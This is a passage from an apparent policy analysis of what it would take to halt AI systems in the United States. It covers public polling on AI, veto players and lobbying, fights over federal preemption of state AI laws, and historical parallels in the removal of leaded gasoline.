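| Technology named as the most important problem (Gallup) | Under 0.5% in July | 1% in August and in September |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March | 53% in September |
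| AI is developing too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63% in February | 64% in September |

Gallup conducted its July interviews on 1–19 July (Gallup, 2026), so most respondents probably hadn't heard of the break-in. The apparent doubling to 1% could be chance, because in a typical Gallup sample of about 1,000 adults it means ten people instead of four or so. The figure had also reached 1% in April, when no comparable incident had happened.

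Quinnipiac's question is the best comparison because the same pollster asked it both times. The March result, reported in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), was 11 points higher than a year earlier. The third row is a weaker comparison because it uses two different pollsters. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) recorded 16% as unsure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September in which nearly everyone gave an opinion on the pace. Excluding the unsure group would raise Pew's 63% to 75%, and the two polls would then show a fall.

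Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* describes a May 2023 survey of 4,415 adults in which 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters saw AI as a threat to humanity. In POLITICO's poll three years later, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The questions differ, but Democratic voters seem to have become the more worried group while the overall level of concern hardly changed. Although a majority has been worried since 2023, Congress has not yet passed a law that would let anyone order a halt.

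Politicians reacted to the break-in much more than the public did. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same month, and Newsom issued his order in September. By then, other news had given politicians more reasons to act. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for leading companies to slow down together. The September polls were all taken amid this news, so a poll in a quieter month might find less support for a pause.

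### The November midterm elections

AI was a minor issue in the midterms of 3 November. Voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Half of registered voters rated the economy as extremely important, and half said the same of healthcare (Khatib, 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*). In a Pew survey of 3,554 adults from 6 to 12 July, voters most wanted to hear candidates talk about prices (Butler, 2026, *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*). In another survey, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

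Some polls did not list AI among the issues voters could choose. Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026), for example, listed eight issues, from the economy (chosen by 48%) to energy policy (1%).

Voters who did care about AI had no obvious way to express it. Labow found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The two parties' voters differed little on the main principle, since about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Candidates cannot easily use an issue against an opponent when voters agree on it and neither party has a clear lead. Meanwhile, AI companies were spending money on the same elections.

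### Data centres and protest

Local fights over data centres show that attention to AI can turn into action. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). EconoTimes cites a later poll in which 72% were opposed. By October, data centres were prominent in major races, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

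Opponents have won some of these fights. In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. The same month, the council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the land for a large project, but the developer went ahead with a redesigned version that did not need the city's water. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, of which about $46 billion were only delayed.

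These campaigns succeed partly because residents know what they stand to lose, and a local council can refuse permission in one vote. People worried about a frontier model have no similar meeting where they can object to it. Opponents of data centres also have different motives. In the March poll, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use, so a developer might satisfy many opponents by paying for its own power supply. Even a campaign that blocks a data centre leaves existing models running in others, though a shortage of computing may slow the development of their successors.

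Data centre campaigns may matter for a halt mainly because they produce organisations. A group with members, a mailing list and experience of council meetings can take up a new demand quickly. An investigator could ask these groups whether they have a position on withdrawing AI systems, and how many members would stay if they took one.

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because a halt that follows it may have been coming anyway. Measuring it means estimating how much more likely the protest made the halt. Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied the rallies that supporters of the American Tea Party movement held across the country on 15 April 2009, comparing places where it rained that day with places where it stayed dry. The dry places had larger rallies, more Republican votes in the 2010 elections and representatives who voted more conservatively. Rain is close to random, so the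 rallies probably caused these differences. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the 1960s found that peaceful protests moved news coverage and votes towards civil rights, while violent ones moved white voters towards candidates who promised order. A count of protesters would therefore miss how the effect of a protest depends on whether it is peaceful or violent.

The European campaign against genetically modified crops is a closer parallel, because large companies wanted to sell the product and no disaster had occurred. Environmental groups and worried shoppers pressured supermarkets and governments in the late 1990s, and the EU then approved no new modified crops until 2004. But farmers could keep growing varieties that were already approved. The campaign stopped new products for about five years, which is more like a pause in releasing AI models than a halt.

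### Whether a halt needs public attention

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is strong evidence that a halt can happen almost unnoticed. The government sent its order on 12 June 2026. Gallup (2026) interviewed people from 1 to 15 June, and fewer than 0.5% named technology as the most important problem. Officials needed cooperation from the company but not from voters. The EU's light-bulb ban, which manufacturers were willing to accept, also began with little public interest.

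The June suspension ended just as quietly after nineteen days. Culpepper would expect a short halt when a company has a strong interest and the public has almost none, but the suspension may also have ended because officials got what they wanted. If they had wanted a longer one, few voters would have supported them.

Public attention seems to matter most when organised interests resist a halt and elected bodies have to approve it. *Silent Spring* aroused the American public years before the government banned most uses of DDT, and German opinion turned further against nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. An official's written request would not have been enough to secure either the DDT ban or Germany's nuclear phase-out.

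Public attention can also work against a halt, as it did when users' protests led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. That was a company's decision, but a government minister who withdrew a popular model could expect the same reaction. An investigator should therefore measure attention to the risk separately from attention to what users would lose in a shutdown. A media count that combined the two would have scored the GPT-4o protests as high salience, although nearly all of that attention was pressure to keep the model running.

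In the United States, as of December 2026, low public attention is no obstacle to the new-model halt, which the government has already carried out without public support. Low attention also mattered little for the government halt, because the president could order agencies to stop using Claude whether or not voters were interested. Gallup's figure for technology stayed at or below 1% between March and September, while the Pentagon was replacing Claude.

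Only the national halt depends on voter support, because Congress would have to pass a law against the wishes of every major developer. About half the public would choose pausing development over continuing it if those were the only options, but hardly anyone considers the issue their top priority, and neither party has made it a signature issue. Nobody has good data on how fast attention to AI risk fades, because no incident has yet raised it enough for a decline to be measurable.

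## Identifying who can block a halt

Few American voters rank AI among the country's main problems, so a fight over withdrawing an AI system would mostly involve people with a direct stake in it. Some of them could refuse outright, and others could sue, lobby or stall until the deadline passed.

### Veto players

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2000) counts each country's veto players, those who must agree to a policy change, to compare how easily countries can change their laws. In Greece, parliament has to agree, while in the United States the House, the Senate and the president all do, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the president.

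Suppose no halt is in force, and the US president wants a halt of two months, the Senate six and the House twelve. Each player will accept any halt that is closer to its own choice than no halt is. The president therefore accepts up to four months, the Senate up to twelve and the House up to twenty-four, so nothing longer than four months can pass. The limit would fall to two months if a fourth player wanted one month, or if the president wanted one month instead of two. In general, policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or their preferences move further apart.

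The Senate makes no difference in this example. Its preference lies between the other two, so it will accept any halt that both of them accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed" and leaves it out of the count. A cabinet secretary who shares the president's views does not add to the count either, even if the order requires both their signatures.

Voting rules also affect who can block a decision. Ending a filibuster in the US Senate takes three-fifths of its members, so 41 senators can stop most bills. Tsebelis argues that major bills therefore needed votes from both parties even when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress. He uses this to explain David Mayhew's finding that Congress passed about as many important laws in those periods as when the parties shared power.

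A court counts as a veto player when it interprets the constitution, because legislators can't easily overrule it. If it only interprets a statute, they can rewrite the statute as long as all the veto players agree on the new wording. Some bodies without a veto can still stop a bill. Tsebelis and Jeannette Money found that the British House of Lords, which can only delay bills, has stopped some by holding them up until an election.

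### Veto coalitions

Tsebelis deliberately counts only institutions and parties. Scholars of environmental diplomacy needed a wider idea, because states cannot force another state to sign a treaty by outvoting it. Gareth Porter and Janet Welsh Brown's textbook *Global Environmental Politics* describes veto coalitions, which are groups of states that can block or weaken an agreement because it would not work without them.

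The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union resisted deep cuts in the talks on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The United States had proposed eventual cuts of up to 95%, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required only a 50% cut by 1999. India and China then stayed out, and their growing industries could have undone the cuts made elsewhere. In 1990 the members created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, with extra money if India and China joined, and both countries did.

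AI companies have similar power. Congress can pass a law without asking them, but somebody who controls the machines has to carry it out. If the developers all refused, the government would have to take over systems that few of its staff know how to run.

### Estimating the chance that everyone agrees

An investigator should start from the written specification of the halt and list everyone whose consent it legally needs. Some of them may be foreign governments, as with Concorde, which Britain had agreed by treaty to build with France. The investigator then removes any player whose veto adds no constraint beyond those of the others, adds everyone who could delay the halt or raise its cost, and estimates what each would lose from the halt by the deadline.

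The next task is to find out who would stop resisting in return for money, an exemption or more time. Germany, for example, paid its utilities for closing nuclear plants early. Makers and users of a product may have different amounts to lose, as they did with DDT, so an offer that satisfies one group may not satisfy the other.

If a halt needs five independent consents and each has an 80% chance, the chance of getting all five is

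0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of calculation famous in *Implementation*, their 1973 book on a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. They counted 70 agreements that the programme needed. If each had an 80% chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all 70 would be less than one in a million.

Multiplying the players' chances of consenting gives the chance that all of them consent only if their decisions are independent. This is a poor assumption in politics, where players watch each other and react to the same news. Without it, if five players must consent and their chances average 80%, the chance that all five consent could be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

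| How the decisions are related | Chance that all five agree |
|---|---|
| Independent | 33% |
| All five always decide the same way | 80% |
| A serious incident, as likely as not, raises each chance to 95%; otherwise each is 65% | 44% |
| Independent, but supporters can ask each player twice | 82% |
| Whatever wins over four players always loses the fifth | 0% |

The third row is probably the most realistic. Its 44% averages 77% after an incident and 12% without one, so that figure would be misleading in either situation. Asking twice helps a lot, but it takes time that a thirty-day deadline may not allow.

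All these percentages are guesses, so their product is most useful for finding the player least likely to consent. If four players each have a 95% chance of consenting and a fifth has a 20% chance, the product is 16%. Making the first four certain to consent would raise it only to 20%, while raising the fifth to 50% would raise it to 41%.

### Who has to consent in the United States

The new-model halt needs only the president's consent, because the Commerce Department answers to the president. The government halt also needs only the president's consent, although lawsuits can block parts of it. A national halt needs the consent of the House, sixty senators and the president, and then has to survive in court.

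The president looks like the hardest of these to win over. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But Trump's administration had suspended two of Anthropic's models in June and spent much of the year removing Claude from the Pentagon. He seems much more willing to act against one company than to stop the industry.

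Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). That will let them write the bills, which Tsebelis considers a real advantage because whoever proposes a bill can pick the version they like best among those the others will accept. Republican senators can still filibuster, and Trump can still veto. If the Republican senators whose votes the Democrats need stand between them and Trump, those senators are absorbed, meaning they would accept any bill that both the Democrats and Trump accept, so Trump's consent is the one that matters.

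Others have no formal say over a national halt but could still obstruct it.

| Actor | How it could obstruct a national halt | What it would lose | What might reduce its resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Lawsuits, lobbying, refusal to cooperate | Most of their revenue | A halt that binds competitors too |
| Cloud and chip firms | Lobbying, slow compliance | Their fastest-growing customers | Freedom to sell computing for other uses |
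| Investors | Selling shares | Savings and pensions | Early notice and a fixed end date |
| Military users | Asking the president for an exemption | Intelligence analysis and planning tools | The exemption, at the price of leaving some models running |
| States with many data centres | Lawsuits and pressure on their members of Congress | Tax revenue and construction jobs | Federal payments |
| Allied governments | Diplomatic pressure, offers to host the companies | Services that run on American models | A part in designing the halt |

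These losses can be very unequal. An ally that mainly uses AI for office work could move staff back to older software, while a company that sells only access to its models would lose all its income.

### Lobbying and election spending

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

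| Company | Period in 2026 | Spending on federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Second quarter | Nearly $2 million |
| Meta | Third quarter | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | Third quarter | About $7.5 million |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to figures in Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta spent the most of any big technology company in the quarter covered by *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that major AI companies' combined spending on lobbyists was 61% higher than a year earlier.

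Election spending is larger. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

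The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and one national set of rules. Public First, which is unrelated to the polling firm of that name, has large backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. An advocate quoted by POGO overlooked this split when complaining that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But a company that wants stricter rules may still oppose a shutdown of its own product, as Anthropic did when it objected to the June suspension.

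The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they spent $21.3 million for or against him in one Democratic primary. Stan's figures for the same race total about $23 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores did not elect a supporter.

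In the general election, most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Super PACs can look more powerful than they are by supporting candidates who would have won anyway, so an investigator should count results in close races. The crypto industry's main network had a success rate of about 92%, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (Molly White, 2026) found that it won only 10 of 18 competitive races. The more important effect may be how many politicians stay quiet because they fear becoming the next target, but this is harder to measure.

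### Financial exposure

According to Campaign Legal Center, the American AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, more than $100 billion in 2026 by September. Suppliers have even more at stake. In October 2025, Microsoft valued its roughly 27% share of OpenAI at about $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In the quarter that ended that month, Nvidia earned $51 billion of its $57 billion revenue from data centres.

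Nvidia has shown that a supplier can get the policies it wants from Washington. Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* reported that the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China and that Congress dropped limits on such sales from the defence bill for fiscal 2026. Lobbying may not have been the only cause of these decisions, and members of both parties are still pushing for restrictions.

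Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026 increased the number of people who would lose money from a halt. The company sold about $81 billion of shares and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offering covered only about a twentieth of the company, so earlier investors, founders and staff would still bear most of the loss. But pension and index funds will probably hold more of the shares over time, and people who have never used Claude would then lose money from a halt too.

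At that price, buying out every Anthropic shareholder would cost about a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. Compensation on Germany's model is therefore realistic for a short or partial halt but not for a permanent one that covers every developer.

Investors can also react before a halt begins. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, according to Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, although fear of regulation was probably only part of the reason. Such a fall may lead a president to back down. In April 2025 Trump suspended most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, while investors were selling US government bonds. If a halt had a thirty-day deadline, investors would have that long to apply the same pressure.

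### The attempts to bar state AI laws

Federal pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Since 2025, many AI companies and the White House have tried to use it against state AI laws. These attempts are a good test of who can block what, because they were well funded and had the president's support.

| Date | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A moratorium on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
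| November 2025 | Similar language for the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | An executive order creating a task force to sue states and withholding some broadband money | It took effect but repealed no state law |
| March 2026 | A White House framework asking Congress for a light national standard | Congress passed no such law |
| June 2026 | A draft House bill to freeze state laws on AI development for three years | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
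| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | The commission asked for public comments |
| November 2026 | A revised House proposal that would leave stronger state laws in place | Still before Congress in December |

The defenders of state laws had little in common. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the fight had drawn in a broader and more diverse coalition for regulation. She also noted the coalition's weakness, saying "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want".

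Republicans tried again within five months (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The June 2026 draft had sponsors from both parties, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), and would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates still opposed it (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*), and a safety group said it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). These groups didn't need to agree on an alternative to stop the bill.

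The companies did better in the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and that in May the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. Colorado had already postponed the law once, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change the state was already moving toward.

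Both sides can therefore block a federal law, and neither has passed one. Like the companies, supporters of a national halt would need every consent, while their opponents would need to withhold only one. The companies failed despite having far more money than any group that campaigns for a halt. A serious incident might change enough minds to pass a halt, but the pre-emption fight doesn't show whether it would.

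The latest House proposal would help states that want their own shutdown power. Broadband Breakfast reports that Obernolte and Trahan's bill covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The November revision would protect stronger state laws, but a state's power to order a shutdown might survive even without it, because that power isn't among the topics listed. California's shorter deadlines for reporting incidents would depend on the revision and on who decides which law is stronger.

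### Europe, China and the argument from rivalry

The European Commission can order the recall of a general-purpose model without a new law, so the EU needs fewer parties to agree to a halt in its own market than the United States does. A new EU law would need the approval of the Parliament and a qualified majority of member governments. Tsebelis shows how much majority voting matters. Before 1987, any government could in practice block a measure. After the Single European Act introduced majority voting, the Community passed hundreds of laws and completed its single market within five years. The Commission also has to consider the response of the United States, which has no vote, because Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

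China's leaders need even fewer parties to agree. In 2021 they banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, and several large companies lost most of their value within days. They also banned bitcoin mining that year, but some miners continued in secret. Even a government with few veto players can therefore fail to carry out a halt.

American opponents of a halt often argue that China would keep developing AI and take the lead. This argument is strongest against a long national halt and weak against a three-week suspension of one model. Barnett accepts that a state which slows down alone risks falling behind, but replies that states can agree to stop together and check on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties. For AI, inspectors could begin with satellite images, power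 supplies and records of chip sales.

Barnett thinks that world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today, and that a war between the United States and China would make an agreement impossible. START is also an imperfect precedent because missiles are easier to count than copies of a model.

An agreement with China would add China to the list of parties that must consent to a halt, but it could also make the other parties' consent much easier to get. Suppose the House, the Senate, the president and the courts each have a 50% chance of accepting a halt by the United States alone. The chance that all four accept is about 6%. If a deal with China raised each of those chances to 90%, and China had a 40% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five accept would be about 26%. These numbers are invented and assume that the decisions are independent, but the example shows why an investigator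 should ask whether an obstacle is a fixed preference or a condition that someone else could meet.

### How veto players protect a halt

Once a halt is law, it becomes the status quo, and anyone who wants to end it needs the consent of everyone who can block a repeal. A president who disliked a halt passed by Congress could not repeal it without the House and the Senate. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no such protection, because the executive branch could impose and lift it alone.

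Political scientists usually describe a trade-off in which countries with more veto players are better at keeping policies and worse at adapting them. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, a paper published by the Inter-American Development Bank, cautions that the field has tended to take this trade-off for granted. Veto players who expect to deal with each other for years may cooperate to change a policy when circumstances change.

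The protection also depends on how legislators write the halt. If it lasts until Congress repeals it, its opponents must pass a new law to end it. If it expires after a year unless Congress renews it, they need only block the renewal, and the same 41 senators who could have protected the halt could end it. A fixed end date may win over a reluctant investor or senator, but it removes most of this protection. Opponents can also weaken a permanent halt without repealing it, by cutting the enforcing agency's budget or appointing officials who won't enforce it.

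## How leaded gasoline and DDT were stopped

Leaded gasoline left the American market in 1925 but returned within about a year. Removing it again took from 1973 to 1996. The federal government ended nearly all farm use of the insecticide DDT in less than two years, from January 1971 to December 1972, but farmers had already cut their use by about five-sixths before then. Companies fought both federal actions in court, and both actions reduced use much more where a cheap substitute existed.

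### The stop of 1925

Adding a little tetraethyl lead to gasoline prevents engine "knock", which happens when fuel burns too early, and lets carmakers build more powerful engines. Researchers at General Motors discovered this in the early 1920s, and the fuel went on sale in February 1923. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey ran the business, which operated through the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation from 1924.

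*A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces the early warnings about leaded gasoline through government archives. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. One official wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont about safety that December, the reply was that nobody had done any experiments but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

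General Motors then paid for a study at the US Bureau of Mines, and the companies gained more control over it as it went on. In September 1923 General Motors asked the bureau not to give newspapers progress reports. By the following June the bureau had to submit its manuscripts for "comment and criticism". Later that summer Ethyl asked for and received the right of "approval" as well. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their letters to each other, in case the letters leaked.

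In late October 1924, five men died after working with tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and 35 of their 44 surviving colleagues fell seriously ill. Some hallucinated, and New York newspapers wrote daily about "looney gas". New York City, New York State, Philadelphia and many other places banned sales of leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that cleared the fuel.

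New York City kept its ban on leaded gasoline for over three years, but most places lifted theirs sooner. In a 1925 letter from Yale University, the physiologist Yandell Henderson complained that New York's Public Health Council had virtually authorised sales at the start of February.

Ethyl stopped selling leaded gasoline nationally on 5 May 1925, after distributing about 300 million gallons, according to *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926). The Surgeon General held a conference fifteen days later, on 20 May. Rosner and Markowitz describe the suspension as a victory that critics won at that conference, whereas Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, calls it a masterful public relations exercise. The dates fit Nriagu's account better, but they don't establish the company's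 motives, and headlines and local bans had already given it good reason to stop.

Cumming opened the conference by admitting that no federal law would let him act even if the additive proved harmful. Henderson pointed out that the government would have had full authority if gasoline were a food, and asked for a law to close the gap. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public noticed. He also said Yale chemists believed other substances could stop engine knock.

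Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who advised Ethyl, made the argument that prevailed. He said the company would stop at once if anyone showed an "actual hazard", but that nobody should give up such a useful product on the basis of opinion.

The conference asked for a publicly funded committee of seven scientists. Howell and colleagues had about seven months, and studied 252 men in two Ohio cities, of whom 134 were drivers and garage workers using leaded fuel. They found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that the slight buildup of lead they had seen in the men's bodies might cause chronic disease after longer exposure, and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service declined to pay for further research, and Kehoe continued it with industry money. Sales resumed in June 1926.

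Dependency depth was low in 1925. Americans burned billions of gallons of gasoline a year, but carmakers had designed nearly every car on the road to run on fuel without lead. Public attention was high, but it centred on the factory deaths, which Ethyl could answer by making its factories safer. Most of the experimental evidence came from research the makers had paid for. No federal official could order a halt, so national sales could stop only if Ethyl agreed.

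The outcome was temporary. Strictly, only the local bans were halts, because a company rather than a public body stopped national sales. A halt that would have burdened the public very little still didn't last, so low dependency alone is not enough to make a halt last.

### Kehoe's science and Patterson's challenge

For the next four decades, Kehoe was the leading American authority on lead. The lead industry built his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director. Needleman notes in *The Removal of Lead from Gasoline* (2000) that most of the data on lead's toxicity came from this one laboratory. Kehoe boasted of much the same thing to a Senate subcommittee in 1966.

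He argued that lead is a natural part of the body, which excretes as much as it takes in, so a typical amount must be harmless. He also argued that poisoning starts only above a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood for young children. He put the safe level in air at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre.

Both claims required a comparison with unexposed people, and Kehoe had none to study. Henderson had pointed out a similar problem in 1925 with Kehoe's animal experiments, where even the control animals had absorbed lead.

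Clair Patterson was a geochemist who had used lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, so he knew how to measure tiny amounts of lead and how easily samples pick it up from their surroundings. In 1965 he published an estimate that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. He estimated the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre. City air held about 1 microgram, 2,000 times as much, and Kehoe's safe level was 200,000 times the natural one. Typical lead levels therefore showed how far the pollution had spread and were not evidence that the lead was safe.

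Patterson told the same Senate subcommittee that health agencies had violated their duties by working with the industry to decide whether lead was dangerous. Nriagu, who plainly admires Patterson, credits him with the first effective challenge to Kehoe. Patterson had not shown how many people lead exposure harmed, only that it was unnatural, but he made it much harder to call the science settled.

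Patterson came from a field that the lead industry had no reason to fund. A count of lead toxicologists in 1960 would have missed him and shown expertise to be almost completely concentrated. Investigators measuring expertise should therefore also look for people with the right skills in neighbouring fields.

By then people had forgotten the earlier fight. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, none of the lawyers in the 1974 lawsuits knew about the 1920s debate. When Chicago banned leaded gasoline in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ordinance the first of its kind, although the newspaper had reported on the bans of the 1920s. Even *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes the original use of lead partly to people's ignorance of the danger.

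### The phase-down, 1973–1996

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power, which the Surgeon General had lacked, to restrict or ban a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Lead was much in the news while Congress was considering the law, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*. Some of the concern was about peeling paint in old housing, which Congress addressed in a separate act that year, so attention to lead paint probably helped the campaign against leaded gasoline.

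The Clean Air Act also required deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants, which carmakers planned to achieve with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so the car industry now needed unleaded gasoline to sell cars. General Motors, which had helped create Ethyl, had sold its share of the company in 1962 and had little left to lose from an end to leaded gasoline.

The EPA issued two rules. One made unleaded gasoline generally available from July 1974, to protect catalytic converters. The other limited lead in all gasoline to protect health, and the industry fought it much harder. Robinson (1972) told the directors of the Lead Industries Association, in *Lead in Gasoline*, that the association had sent every member of Congress the Interior Department's comments on the proposal that August. The comments probably did not support the EPA, since a trade group chose to circulate them. The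 EPA proposed the health limits twice but did not adopt them. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then went to court and won an order giving the agency 30 days to decide.

When the EPA (1973) announced limits on lead in gasoline, each gallon contained two to three grams. The limits would start at 1.7 grams per gallon in July 1975 and tighten each year, eventually cutting lead by 60 to 65%. The agency estimated the cost at up to $75 million, or less than a tenth of a cent per gallon.

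Additive makers and refiners sued. Two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set the limits aside in December 1974. The full court reheard the case, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, and upheld the limits five to four in 1976.

The companies had argued that the EPA must prove that lead from gasoline alone caused actual harm. That would have been almost impossible, because people also take in lead from food, paint and dust, and a blood test can't show which source it came from. The court held by a one-vote majority that to "endanger" means to threaten harm, so the agency could act on a significant risk and could consider gasoline's contribution to people's total lead exposure. This ended the legal force of Kehoe's argument that a product should stay on sale until somebody proves it does damage.

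About 90% of American gasoline still contained lead when the court ruled. The first limits, which the EPA had postponed, took effect in October 1979. By the early 1980s lead in gasoline had fallen by about 80%, partly because of the limits and partly because drivers were replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded fuel.

In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the limits on lead in gasoline. It was widely expected to relax them, but the EPA tightened them in October 1982. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* gives two reasons: the public firmly opposed relaxing the rules, and many refiners changed sides. Refiners that had already bought equipment for making high-octane fuel without lead did not want competitors to avoid the same expense. New evidence from the Centers for Disease Control on the health risks also made it harder to relax the limits.

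Small refineries still objected, so the EPA let refiners trade the right to add lead. From late 1982, leaded gasoline could contain an average of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon across the refineries in a trade. For example, a large refinery that made 100 million gallons with 0.9 grams in each would have 20 million grams to spare. A small refinery making 50 million gallons could buy that allowance and use 1.5 grams per gallon, and the two together would still average 1.1. At the usual price of under a cent per gram, this would cost the small refinery less than $200,000. Newell and Rogers report that by 1987 refiners were trading the rights to over half the lead they used.

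The EPA (1985) then cut the limit from 1.1 grams to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986. Drivers had been putting leaded fuel in 16% of the vehicles that required unleaded, so the agency now expected lead use in 1988 to be 67% higher than it had predicted in 1982. The agency's analysts estimated that the cut would cost refiners $608 million in 1986. They valued the benefit to children's health at about $600 million and the savings on vehicle maintenance at about $900 million, before counting any effect on adults' blood pressure. *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* (Wilson, 1985) reports that the agency expected the cut to spare 172,000 children from harm in 1986 alone.

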